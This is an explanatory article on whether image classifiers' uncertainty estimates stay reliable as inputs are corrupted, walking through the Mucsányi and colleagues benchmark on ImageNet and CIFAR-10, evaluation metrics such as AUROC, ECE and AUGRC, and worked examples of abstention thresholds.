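# Do uncertainty estimates stay reliable longer than the classifiers they describe when inputs are perturbed?

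## What is an uncertainty estimate, and what would it mean for it to stay reliable longer than its classifier?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as a thousand kinds of animals and objects. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on pictures with known labels, and all classifiers make mistakes. An uncertainty estimate is a number attached to one prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Many methods instead report a confidence, which should be lower when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes two uses for these numbers. When a network's confidence is low, a doctor can take over the diagnosis, or a self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors to detect obstacles.

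Such a safeguard matters most when the input differs from the training pictures, because that is when the classifier makes the most mistakes. But the estimate usually comes from the same network as the prediction, so whatever damages one may damage the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reported that estimates trained on large amounts of data stay reliable longer than their classifiers. Whether they do depends a good deal on what the estimate is for.

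### From one image to a confidence

*Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) compares two photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. One shows an unmistakable penguin. The other also shows a penguin, but it looks as much like a seal or perhaps a beaver. Suppose a classifier has only these three classes. For the unclear photograph, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, say 2.0 for penguin, 1.0 for seal and 0.1 for beaver. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, giving positive numbers that add up to 1, in this case 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier predicts penguin, and the largest number, 0.66, is the maximum softmax probability, the simplest confidence measure in use. A related measure is the entropy of the three probabilities,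 −Σ p log p, which depends on all of them rather than only the largest. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally.

The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that these numbers are the chances of being right, though they look like it. The exponential function grows fast, so a small change in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

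A prediction can also be uncertain for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the image itself lacks information, as in the unclear penguin photograph, and more training would not remove it. It is common. Kirchhof cites a finding that people disagree about the class of 29.9% of ImageNet's images. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, e.g. because its training data contained few pictures of that kind, and more data can reduce it.

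Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the plain softmax confidence. A deep ensemble is a set of independently trained networks, often five. The average of their probabilities is the prediction, and their disagreement is a further sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running it repeatedly on the same image, each time with a random selection of its internal units switched off. Both methods need a lot of computation, which grows in proportion to the number of networks or runs. Evidential models need only one run. They output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. It is built from a count of "evidence" for each class and is flat when there is no evidence for any class.

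Other methods add a second output, called a "head", to the network and train it to predict either the classifier's loss (the penalty that training tries to minimise) or the chance that the predicted class is correct. Feature-distance scores don't use the class probabilities. The best known, the Mahalanobis method, finds the centre of each class's training images in the network's internal feature space, then measures how far a new image is from the nearest centre, adjusting for how much the features normally vary. Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods, including all of these.

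### Four jobs, and ten photographs

An uncertainty estimate may be used for correctness prediction, abstention, calibration or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Success at one does not imply success at the others. Suppose, for example, that a classifier trained on clear photographs labels the following ten photographs, four of which show fog.

| Photo | Confidence | Prediction | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
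| 1 | 0.99 | right | clear |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | fog |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | fog |
| 4 | 0.96 | right | clear |
| 5 | 0.95 | wrong | clear |
| 6 | 0.94 | right | clear |
| 7 | 0.93 | right | clear |
| 8 | 0.91 | wrong | fog |
| 9 | 0.90 | wrong | fog |
| 10 | 0.87 | wrong | clear |

Correctness prediction means telling right predictions from wrong ones by their uncertainty. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table has six right predictions and four wrong ones, so there are 24 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has higher confidence in 22 of them, all except the pairs of photo 5 with photo 6 and photo 5 with photo 7. The AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

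In abstention, also known as selective classification, the classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes other inputs to, for example, a human reviewer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. With a threshold of 0.92, the classifier answers seven photographs and gets six right, so its accuracy is 86% at 70% coverage. Its base accuracy, the share it gets right when it never abstains, is 60%. Plotting accuracy against coverage for different thresholds gives the accuracy–coverage curve, and AUAC is the area under it. Averaging the accuracy over the ten possible coverage levels gives an AUAC of about 0.85 here, against 0.89 for a perfect ranking of the same predictions. AUAC rises with the classifier's accuracy as well as with the quality of its uncertainty estimates, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the estimates are good. A classifier that is right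 nine times out of ten would average 0.90 even with random confidences.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves and not their order. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, then, in the example Guo and colleagues use, 80 of them should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

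ECE = Σ (number of predictions in the bin / n) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

With bins 0.1 wide, photos 9 and 10 share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.885 and an accuracy of zero. The other eight have a mean confidence of 0.954 and an accuracy of 0.75. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.885 + 0.8 × 0.204, or 0.34, which is very poor. The classifier is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.60.

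So the confidences in the table rank the predictions well but are badly wrong as probabilities. An estimate can also have the opposite fault. If every photograph gets a confidence of 0.60, which equals the classifier's overall accuracy, the ECE is exactly zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 (ties count as half) and no threshold improves on the base accuracy.

OOD detection is the task of telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it. AUROC can measure this too, by comparing clear photographs with foggy ones. The clear photograph has the higher softmax confidence in 12 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5 and softmax confidence is no better than chance at finding fog. A detector that flags exactly the four foggy photographs has an AUROC of 1 for OOD detection but only 0.58 for correctness prediction, because the classifier gets two foggy photographs right and two clear ones wrong. Abstaining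 on the flagged photographs leaves six answers, four of them correct. Abstaining instead on the four photographs with the lowest softmax confidence leaves five correct.

OOD detection and correctness prediction conflict because fog changes a photograph of a penguin without changing its correct label. A good OOD detector should give high uncertainty to every foggy photograph, whereas a good correctness predictor should do so only where the classifier errs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the medical example of a classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It has excellent accuracy on the images it accepts but poor coverage, so the system would be safe but the hospital could not use it with the new scanner.

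In real models, too, an uncertainty estimate can be good at one task and poor at another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel used plain softmax confidence to predict correctness and measured an AUROC of 0.93, yet the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a common network design. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at abstention, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images far from the training data, and evidential models did badly at both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) trained the same network design in two ways on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The version trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, was slightly more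 accurate and better at recognising handwritten digits as unlike its training data, but its confidence was a worse guide to when to abstain on ordinary test images.

The Mahalanobis method shows most clearly that an uncertainty estimate can be good at one task and poor at another. Mucsányi and colleagues found that it was the best of their ImageNet methods at detecting moderately corrupted images, but nearly useless for separating right from wrong predictions on clean ones. It did well at detection partly because it was the only method to learn from examples of that corruption level, and its advantage disappeared one level higher. Evidential models are a less clear example from the same benchmark. They had the best AUROC for correctness prediction but a below-average AUAC, because their classifiers were less accurate.

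Poor calibration, at least, is often easy to fix with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. Engineers choose the temperature after training so that the probabilities best fit a separate set of labelled examples. For the unclear penguin photograph, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.66 to 0.50 without changing the predicted class.

Temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration. For one 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It never changes the predicted class, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits always preserves the predicted class. The order of confidences between images can change, but Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in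 *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that this requires rather finely tuned logits. In their experiments, temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE but left performance at abstention largely unchanged. A better ECE is therefore no evidence of a better ranking. It is also little assurance of reliability on unfamiliar inputs, because the method as Guo and colleagues present it assumes that the examples used to set the temperature come from the same distribution as the test images.

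### Two ways to perturb an image

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a classifier receives in use and those it was trained on, with no attacker involved. Fog, a dirty lens or a new scanner can all cause it. The standard test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by degrading ImageNet's validation photographs with software. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists its fifteen main corruption types in four groups: noise (e.g. Gaussian noise), blur (e.g. motion blur), weather (e.g. snow and fog) and digital effects (e.g. JPEG compression). Each type is applied at severities 1 to 5, which gives 75 degraded versions of each of the 50,000 photographs. CIFAR-10-C is made the same way from the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is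 much smaller than ImageNet, with 50,000 training pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels compared with about 1.28 million training photographs.

These tests are convenient because the correct label is known and the strength of the corruption is adjustable, but they have limits. At severity 5 the corruption often hides the object, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out. An error on such an image reveals little about the classifier, and high uncertainty is the only sensible output. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) notes that the corruptions do not cover all real-world variation, which has led other researchers to add corruptions unlike the original ones and corruptions that respect the three-dimensional layout of a scene. An early account of ImageNet-C, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*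 (2018), also found that corruption tests on 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger images.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, of size at most ε, chosen to make a model fail. Size is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 lets each value change by at most 8, which most people would hardly notice. Fog does not depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker searches the permitted changes for one that harms a particular model most. Hendrycks and Dietterich explicitly exclude such worst cases from their benchmark, ImageNet-C, so a good result on it is not evidence that a model resists attack. An attacker can also choose to target the predicted class, the confidence or both, and so partly determines which fails first.

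### The question

Checking whether an uncertainty estimate stays reliable longer than its classifier means comparing their declines on a common scale. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, but an accuracy of 0.5 among a thousand classes is far above chance. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore rescale their measures so that 0 is random performance and 1 is perfect. The comparison also depends on the task used to evaluate the estimate. AUAC tends to fall whenever accuracy falls, even if the estimate ranks inputs as well as before, while AUROC has no such built-in link. Older evidence mostly pointed to a joint decline, but it concerned calibration, which is a different task. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a large comparison from 2019 found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under distribution shift.

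We can test this with one classifier, one uncertainty estimate and one specified job for the estimate. We raise the corruption severity or ε step by step, and at each step measure both the classifier's accuracy and the estimate's performance at that job. Accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. Does the estimate's performance fall later than accuracy, at the same time, or sooner?

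## Where does the claim come from, and what was measured?

The claim comes from one short experiment in a paper about a different subject. Mucsányi and colleagues posted their benchmark in February 2024, revised it in November, and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They mainly wanted to know whether any method can give separate numbers for an image's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and they found none that could. On ImageNet, twelve of the methods they tested produce both numbers, and for all twelve the two had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so images with a high value on one usually had a high value on the other.

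The robustness experiment comes near the end of the paper. People add uncertainty estimates to make systems more reliable, so the estimates need to keep working on unforeseen inputs. In an earlier version of the paper, Mucsányi and colleagues wrote that a system can base abstention on these estimates only if, as corruption grows stronger, they keep performing well for longer than the classifier stays accurate.

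### The set-up

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented all nineteen methods so that differences in the results would not come from differences between other people's code. Seven of the methods give one number per image directly. The other twelve, which include deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential models, give a distribution over lists of class probabilities, which must then be reduced to a single number, such as the entropy of the average list or the amount by which the lists disagree. They tried fourteen such formulas and generally reported the best one for each method. The results therefore show what a method can do with a well-chosen formula, which a first-time user may not have. The choice hardly mattered for some methods, but for deep ensembles the disagreement formulas were among the worst at correctness prediction.

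Eighteen of the nineteen methods were compared on ImageNet. DUQ, which scores an image by its distance from learned class centres, was left out because of memory and stability problems. Each of the eighteen started from the same ResNet-50, already fully trained on ImageNet, and continued training for 50 more epochs (passes through the training pictures). The baseline, an ordinary network with no special uncertainty method, reached an accuracy of 0.785. On CIFAR-10, all nineteen methods used a WideResNet 28-10, which has fewer but much wider layers than ResNet-50. Most were trained from scratch for 200 epochs.

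For each method, an automated search tried ten combinations of training settings and kept the one that gave the best AUROC for predicting correctness on validation images. Mucsányi and colleagues then trained the method with those settings five times, using different random seeds, and reported the mean, minimum and maximum. The benchmark took about a year and a half of computing time on a single graphics card.

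The search selected models for the AUROC of their uncertainty estimates, not for accuracy. This probably raised the starting AUROC, but it can't by itself explain why the AUROC stayed high under corruption on ImageNet, because the CIFAR-10 models went through the same kind of search and their AUROC fell.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested robustness without training the models further. The models classified corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C at severities 1 to 5, and the researchers compared accuracy, AUROC and AUAC at each severity.

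### ImageNet: the ranking holds while accuracy collapses

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 27% at severity 2 and was below 0.25 at severity 5. The AUROC for correctness prediction stayed almost constant. Even at severity 5, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one nearly as often as on clean photographs.

The main chart shows only Monte Carlo dropout, but the appendix has curves for the other methods, and all except Mahalanobis look similar. This agreement is weaker evidence than eighteen independent results would be, because all eighteen methods started from the same pretrained network and the five seeds repeated only the last 50 epochs. If something about that network's initial training made its confidence robust, every method could have inherited that robustness.

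The methods did differ in how well they ranked predictions. The two evidential models had a higher AUROC than the other methods on clean images, and their lead widened as the corruption grew. But when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracies, the evidential models lost their advantage.

There is less evidence on calibration. Mucsányi and colleagues report that the ECE also remained robust on ImageNet, but they show the comparison only up to severity 1, the mildest level. At that level, one of the evidential models and the shallow ensemble (a single network with several output heads) were better calibrated than on clean photographs. This does not necessarily mean that their estimates got better. Suppose a classifier is underconfident on clean images, with a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.78. If mild corruption lowers these to 0.58 and 0.65, the gap shrinks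 from 0.13 to 0.07 only because accuracy fell faster than confidence. If accuracy keeps falling faster, the classifier will soon be overconfident.

An appendix to the benchmark gives some evidence for the higher severities. It uses a log score, which is best when confidence is near 1 for right predictions and near 0 for wrong ones, so it depends on both ranking and calibration. On ImageNet this score stayed roughly constant for all methods as severity rose. A forecaster who knew only the classifier's overall accuracy, and gave every image that number as its confidence, would have an average penalty of 0.52 at an accuracy of 0.785 and 0.56 at 0.25. The two ends of the severity range are therefore about equally hard by this measure, so a large growth in overconfidence should have shown up in the score.

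The abstention metric, AUAC, fell along with accuracy, as one would expect, but it exceeded accuracy by a growing margin as the perturbations became more severe. Mucsányi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the estimates become relatively better for abstention, though a less accurate classifier also leaves more errors for abstention to remove.

### CIFAR-10: the ranking falls with accuracy

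On CIFAR-10, the same experiment gave the opposite result. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as very similar to the one on ImageNet, but the AUROC fell along with it for every method except Mahalanobis. They conclude that uncertainty estimates for corrupted CIFAR-10 images "are not to be trusted".

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Network | ResNet-50 | WideResNet 28-10 |
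| Training | 50 more epochs for a pretrained network | mostly 200 epochs from scratch |
| Methods | 18 | 19 |
| Accuracy as severity rises | from 0.785 to below 0.25 | similar drop |
| AUROC for correctness prediction | almost constant | falls with accuracy |
| ECE at severity 1 | holds up, sometimes improves | clearly worse for several methods |

The results on clean CIFAR-10 images showed no sign of this. The best methods had an AUROC of 0.95, and all except Mahalanobis had an AUAC above 0.99, so a user who abstained on a tiny share of images would have had almost no errors left. A hospital or factory that checked its uncertainty estimates only on ordinary test images would have found them excellent.

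Calibration could fail at the first level of corruption. SNGP, one of the nineteen methods, is designed to become more uncertain the further an image is from the training data, which is desirable under corruption. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues found that SNGP had the best calibration of any method tested on clean CIFAR-10 images, with an ECE of 0.005. At severity 1, its ECE was 0.084, no better than the plain baseline's.

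The ranking of methods also differs between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the methods on thirteen measures and calculated the correlation between the two datasets' rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.515 for the AUROC of correctness prediction and only 0.220 for accuracy. On nine of the thirteen measures, the top method was different. They conclude that nobody should use performance on CIFAR-10 to estimate performance on ImageNet, and they advise researchers to test at the scale of the intended use before making basic design choices.

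If results on small pictures do not carry over to ImageNet, results on ImageNet may not carry over to other kinds of images either, such as X-rays. The CIFAR-10 result also agrees with more of the earlier work than the ImageNet result, which was the exception that needed explaining. Mucsányi and colleagues note that several earlier benchmarks had found that uncertainty estimates lack robustness, and that their own CIFAR-10 experiments support those findings.

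### Why the Mahalanobis method is different

The Mahalanobis method behaved unlike the others on both datasets, mostly because of how it is built. It first shifts the image's pixels slightly, in a direction chosen to make clean and corrupted images easier to tell apart. It then measures the distance to the nearest class centre in several layers of the network and combines these distances into one score, using weights learned from a held-out set of images, half clean and half corrupted at severity 2. None of these steps takes into account whether the classifier was right.

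At detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, the method lost its lead to the shallow and deep ensembles at severity 3, and it did worse than the plain baseline at severities 4 and 5. The other methods, which were not tuned on corrupted images, improved steadily with severity because heavier corruption is easier to detect. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the method cannot generalise well beyond the level it trained on. The results for DDU support this explanation. DDU also uses distances in feature space, but it had no corrupted examples to learn from and was the worst method at severity 2, with a detection AUROC of 0.675, so the tuning seems to have mattered more than the use of distances.

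This result is awkward for a safeguard because the strength of the next disturbance is usually unknown. A detector tuned on light fog may do worse in heavy fog than using no special method.

The Mahalanobis method remained poor at predicting whether the classifier was correct on corrupted images. A chart of its AUROC against severity would also show no collapse, but only because its AUROC started low, so a flat curve is evidence of a reliable estimate only when the starting AUROC is high.

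Its AUROC for correctness prediction rose with severity in one situation, when Mucsányi and colleagues tested all methods on mixtures of clean and corrupted photographs. The classifier is wrong more often on the corrupted ones, so a score that only detects corruption will also separate right from wrong predictions to some degree, even if it can't do so within either group. The AUROC therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the estimate.

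This also matters for the main result. The ImageNet curves use only corrupted images, but the fifteen corruption types do not damage a photograph equally at the same severity. If the most damaged photographs get both the lowest confidence and the most errors, that alone will keep the AUROC high. Because the curves give a single value for each severity, they could also hide a corruption type on which the estimates fail.

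### Longer on which scale?

To say that an estimate lasts longer than its classifier, one has to compare a fall in AUROC with a fall in accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues rescale both with the formula

normalised value = (measured value − random value) / (1 − random value)

The random value is 0.5 for AUROC and 1/C for accuracy among C classes, which is 0.001 on ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The formula barely changes accuracy on ImageNet, so 0.785 stays at about 0.785 and 0.25 becomes about 0.249. It changes AUROC much more. The ten photographs in the previous section had an AUROC of 0.92, which becomes 0.83, and the formula doubles the size of any fall in AUROC.

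The correction makes the test harder for the estimates, and on CIFAR-10 it changed the outcome. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues remark that the raw CIFAR-10 curves seem at first glance to show uncertainty estimates outlasting accuracy, but that this impression disappears after normalisation. In an invented example, corruption lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75 and AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, so the raw loss is 0.20 for accuracy and only 0.10 for AUROC. After normalisation, accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.72 and AUROC from 0.90 to 0.70, so the losses are nearly equal.

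Normalisation gives the two scales the same endpoints, but it doesn't necessarily make the values in between comparable. A normalised accuracy of 0.5 on ImageNet means that about half the predictions are wrong, while a normalised AUROC of 0.5 means that the estimate puts one pair in four in the wrong order. There is no obvious sense in which these are equally bad. One could also compare how many times larger the share of errors becomes. In the invented example, the share of wrong predictions rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while the share of pairs in the wrong order rises threefold, from 5% to 15%. By that measure the estimate lasts longer than the classifier, although the earlier comparison of the same data gave a tie.

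The statement that AUROC and accuracy fall at the same rate on CIFAR-10 therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. The ImageNet result hardly depends on it, because a curve that stays flat on one scale stays flat on any other reasonable one, and accuracy fell by more than two thirds. An AUROC that began at 0.85, for example, would have to drop to about 0.61 to match that loss on the normalised scale. A fall of that size would not fit the description "almost constant", whatever the exact values were.

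On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues measured a slower decline in the uncertainty estimates than in the classifiers. "Longer" could also mean that the estimate is still good enough for its job after the classifier no longer is, but testing that requires a minimum standard for each, and the benchmark sets none. A clinic might require an AUROC of at least 0.90 before it lets software decide which scans a doctor should see, but accept an accuracy of 0.70. An estimate with a constant AUROC of 0.85 would never meet the clinic's requirement, even on clean images, though its curve is flatter than the classifier's.

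### What Mucsányi and colleagues concluded

The paper's conclusion is that uncertainty estimates outlast their classifiers "when trained on large amounts of data" and can protect the classifiers only "to some extent". Other parts of the paper make stronger claims. The robustness section is headed "Uncertainties are Robust to Distribution Shifts", without any condition, and ends with the claim that the ImageNet results underline the trustworthiness of existing methods. The qualified conclusion fits the evidence better, since half of the experiments gave the opposite result.

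Even the careful version's first qualification goes slightly beyond the data. ImageNet has far more training pictures than CIFAR-10, but the two experiments also differ in network, training schedule, picture size and number of classes, so we cannot tell which of these differences changed the result. Elsewhere in the paper, Mucsányi and colleagues write more tentatively that the great variety of natural images in ImageNet possibly resolves the problem.

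They name two limitations. First, they used only two datasets, both for classification. Their main subject required images labelled by several people, because they treated disagreement between people as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and these were the only larger datasets of that kind. The robustness experiment, which tests whether AUROC outlasts accuracy, needs only correct labels, so other researchers can repeat it on almost any labelled dataset. Second, they concentrated on models that had finished training on a large dataset. Models with little training data may behave differently.

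The shifted images were also limited to degraded test photographs, so the classifier was not tested on images from a new camera or a different country, or on objects in unusual poses. The experiments did not include an attacker searching for images that would make a wrong prediction look certain. Mucsányi and colleagues encourage others to repeat their experiments with future large-scale estimators, on both clean and perturbed test images.

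They don't quantify "to some extent". A constant AUROC means that the uncertainty estimates rank the predictions about as well as before, but a user who abstains on the least confident predictions also needs to know how many of the remaining answers are wrong. At severity 5, where fewer than a quarter of all predictions are right, a large share of the remaining answers could still be wrong.

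## If the ranking survives while accuracy collapses, how much protection is left?

AUROC does not depend on how many predictions are wrong. A classifier that is right 80% of the time can have the same AUROC as one that is right 25% of the time, but a user who acts on a classifier's most confident answers is much safer with the more accurate one.

AUROC can rise even as a classifier gets worse. Suppose that heavier fog makes the classifier in the first section's table get photos 6 and 7 wrong as well, with unchanged confidences. Base accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. The four remaining correct predictions now all have higher confidence than the six wrong ones, so AUROC rises from 0.92 to 1. The user gains nothing, because a threshold just above 0.95 gave the same four error-free answers before the fog thickened. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction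 And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, discuss an experiment of this kind. They doubt that real networks behave this way, because a network that changes its prediction will rarely keep exactly the same confidence.

### One threshold at two accuracies

We can use a simple model to estimate how much protection a constant AUROC leaves. Suppose the AUROC stays at 0.85, the median that Galil and colleagues measured across 523 ImageNet classifiers. Assume also that the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the right predictions have the higher mean. We can shift and scale the scores so that both standard deviations are 1 and the wrong predictions have a mean of 0.

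If the right predictions have a mean of d, the difference between a random right score and a random wrong score is normal with mean d and standard deviation √2. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.85 requires d = 1.47.

Suppose an engineer tests the classifier on clear images, where its base accuracy is 80%, and wants 95% of the predictions it accepts to be right. A threshold of 1.10 achieves this by accepting 64.2% of the right predictions and 13.5% of the wrong ones. Corruption then lowers the base accuracy to 25%, while the two distributions and the threshold stay the same. The results for every 1,000 images are as follows.

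| | Base accuracy 80% | Base accuracy 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 800 | 250 |
| Right predictions answered | 513 | 160 |
| Wrong predictions | 200 | 750 |
| Wrong predictions answered | 27 | 101 |
| Coverage | 54% | 26% |
| Accuracy on answered images | 95% | 61% |

The threshold filters exactly as well as before, but it has many more errors to filter. In terms of odds, the arithmetic is

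odds that an answer is right = odds that a prediction is right × (share of right predictions answered / share of wrong predictions answered)

The last factor is 0.642/0.135, or 4.75, in both cases. At a base accuracy of 80%, the odds that a prediction is right are 4 to 1, and multiplying by 4.75 gives 19 to 1, which is 95%. At 25%, the odds are 1 to 3, and the same factor gives about 1.6 to 1, or 61%.

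An accuracy of 61% is far better than 25%, so the uncertainty estimate is still useful. But the engineer promised at most one wrong answer in 20, and the system now gives nearly eight.

To restore 95% accuracy on the images the classifier answers, the engineer has to raise the threshold until the filtering factor is 57, which raises the odds of a right answer from 1/3 to 19. In this model that happens at a threshold of about 3.16, which only 4.5% of right predictions and 0.08% of wrong ones exceed. Out of 10,000 images, the classifier answers about 114 correctly and 6 incorrectly, so coverage is 1.2% and human reviewers have to handle the rest.

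The 1.2% figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions, because it concerns only the most confident predictions, and AUROC gives little information about those. On clean ImageNet photographs, Galil and colleagues found that the large network EfficientNet-V2-XL could not guarantee 95% accuracy at any coverage, because some of its most confident predictions were wrong. A less accurate network, ViT-B/32-SAM, exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A classifier with a few very confident errors might never get back to 95% accuracy, however high the threshold.

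Another assumption of the model is that corruption doesn't change the confidence scores. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, they would have to fall. The odds that a prediction is right drop from 4 to 1/3, a factor of 12, so the odds implied by each confidence should drop by the same factor, which would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.61. With this adjustment, the system would answer about 2.5% of the images at the original threshold and be right on 92% of them. The AUROC would still be 0.85, the same as when the confidences stay fixed and the system answers a quarter of the images with poor accuracy.

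Real classifiers probably fall in between. Mucsányi and colleagues report a roughly constant log score on ImageNet, which suggests that confidence fell somewhat along with accuracy. A fixed threshold might therefore have given better than 61% there, though with lower coverage.

### Separating the classifier's errors from the ranking's

The engineer's threshold let through 27 errors per 1,000 images at first and 101 later. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines the generalised risk as this quantity, the share of all inputs that the classifier answers wrongly. Unlike the error rate on answered inputs, it includes the inputs on which the classifier abstains in the denominator. The paper's metric, the AUGRC, is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage, and lower is better.

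The AUGRC has a simple formula. Averaging over all coverage levels is the same as picking a random image and using its confidence as the threshold. The AUGRC is then the chance that a second random image is both wrong and more confident than the first. For a base accuracy a, this can happen in two ways:

- Both images are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². The second is the more confident one half the time, which contributes (1 − a)²/2.
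- The second image is wrong and the first is right, which has probability a(1 − a). The wrong one is the more confident with probability 1 − AUROC, which contributes a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC).

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − a)²/2 + a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC)

The first term comes from the classifier alone. It is the AUGRC that would remain with a perfect ranking, because a classifier that must eventually answer everything must eventually give its wrong answers too. The second term is the cost of an imperfect ranking. With an AUROC of 0.85, the terms are:

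| | a = 0.8 | a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors | 0.020 | 0.281 |
| Ranking's errors | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| AUGRC | 0.044 | 0.309 |

The total grows sevenfold to 0.309, and nearly all of the growth is in the first term. A better uncertainty estimate could remove at most 0.028 of that, compared with more than half of the smaller total at 80% accuracy.

The formula also makes precise what it means for the ranking to survive. With random confidences, the AUGRC would be (1 − a)/2, or 0.100 at the higher accuracy and 0.375 at the lower. The actual values of 0.044 and 0.309 are both 70% of the way from random to perfect. In general this share is 2 × AUROC − 1, which is the normalised AUROC that Mucsányi and colleagues plot. Their flat curve therefore means that the estimates keep removing the same share of the avoidable harm as accuracy falls, while the unavoidable harm grows.

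Traub and colleagues measured how much the AUGRC rises when small images are corrupted. For plain softmax confidence, the AUGRC rose from 0.005 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.068 on corrupted ones, averaged over the five severities, and from 0.055 to 0.187 on CIFAR-100. The choice of method made much less difference, as all thirteen methods they compared on corrupted CIFAR-100 images scored between 0.175 and 0.214.

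These totals can't show whether the classifier or the ranking was responsible. A good AUGRC can also hide a worse ranking. If training raises a classifier's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 but lowers its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75, its AUGRC improves from 0.175 to 0.140. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses AUGRC to measure uncertainty quality across methods that also differ in accuracy. It reports that several of the training methods tested raised accuracy under attack while making the ranking worse. Anyone who reports AUGRC should therefore also report accuracy or AUROC, so that readers can calculate the other from the formula.

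### What a perfect ranking could achieve

A perfect ranking puts every right prediction ahead of every wrong one. As coverage c increases from zero, the classifier's accuracy on answered images is therefore 1 until c reaches a, its accuracy on all images. Every answer added after that is wrong, so accuracy on answered images is a/c, which falls to a at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call this curve the perfect-ordering upper bound.

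If a hospital's reviewers can check 46% of the images, the classifier has to answer the other 54%. At a base accuracy of 80%, a perfect ranking would make all of those answers right. At 25%, even a perfect ranking would make only 0.25/0.54, or 46%, of them right. The example's ranking, with an AUROC of 0.85, achieves about 42%. No improvement to the uncertainty estimate would make this system acceptable at that accuracy, so the hospital needs either more reviewers or a better classifier.

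Real estimates usually can't reach the bound, because it assumes a ranking made with knowledge of which predictions are correct. If two images look equally ambiguous and the classifier is right about only one, no score computed from the images can reliably identify which. Rabanser and Papernot treat this irreducible noise as one of five reasons classifiers fall short of the bound. The others include the classifier's own limits and errors in its ranking.

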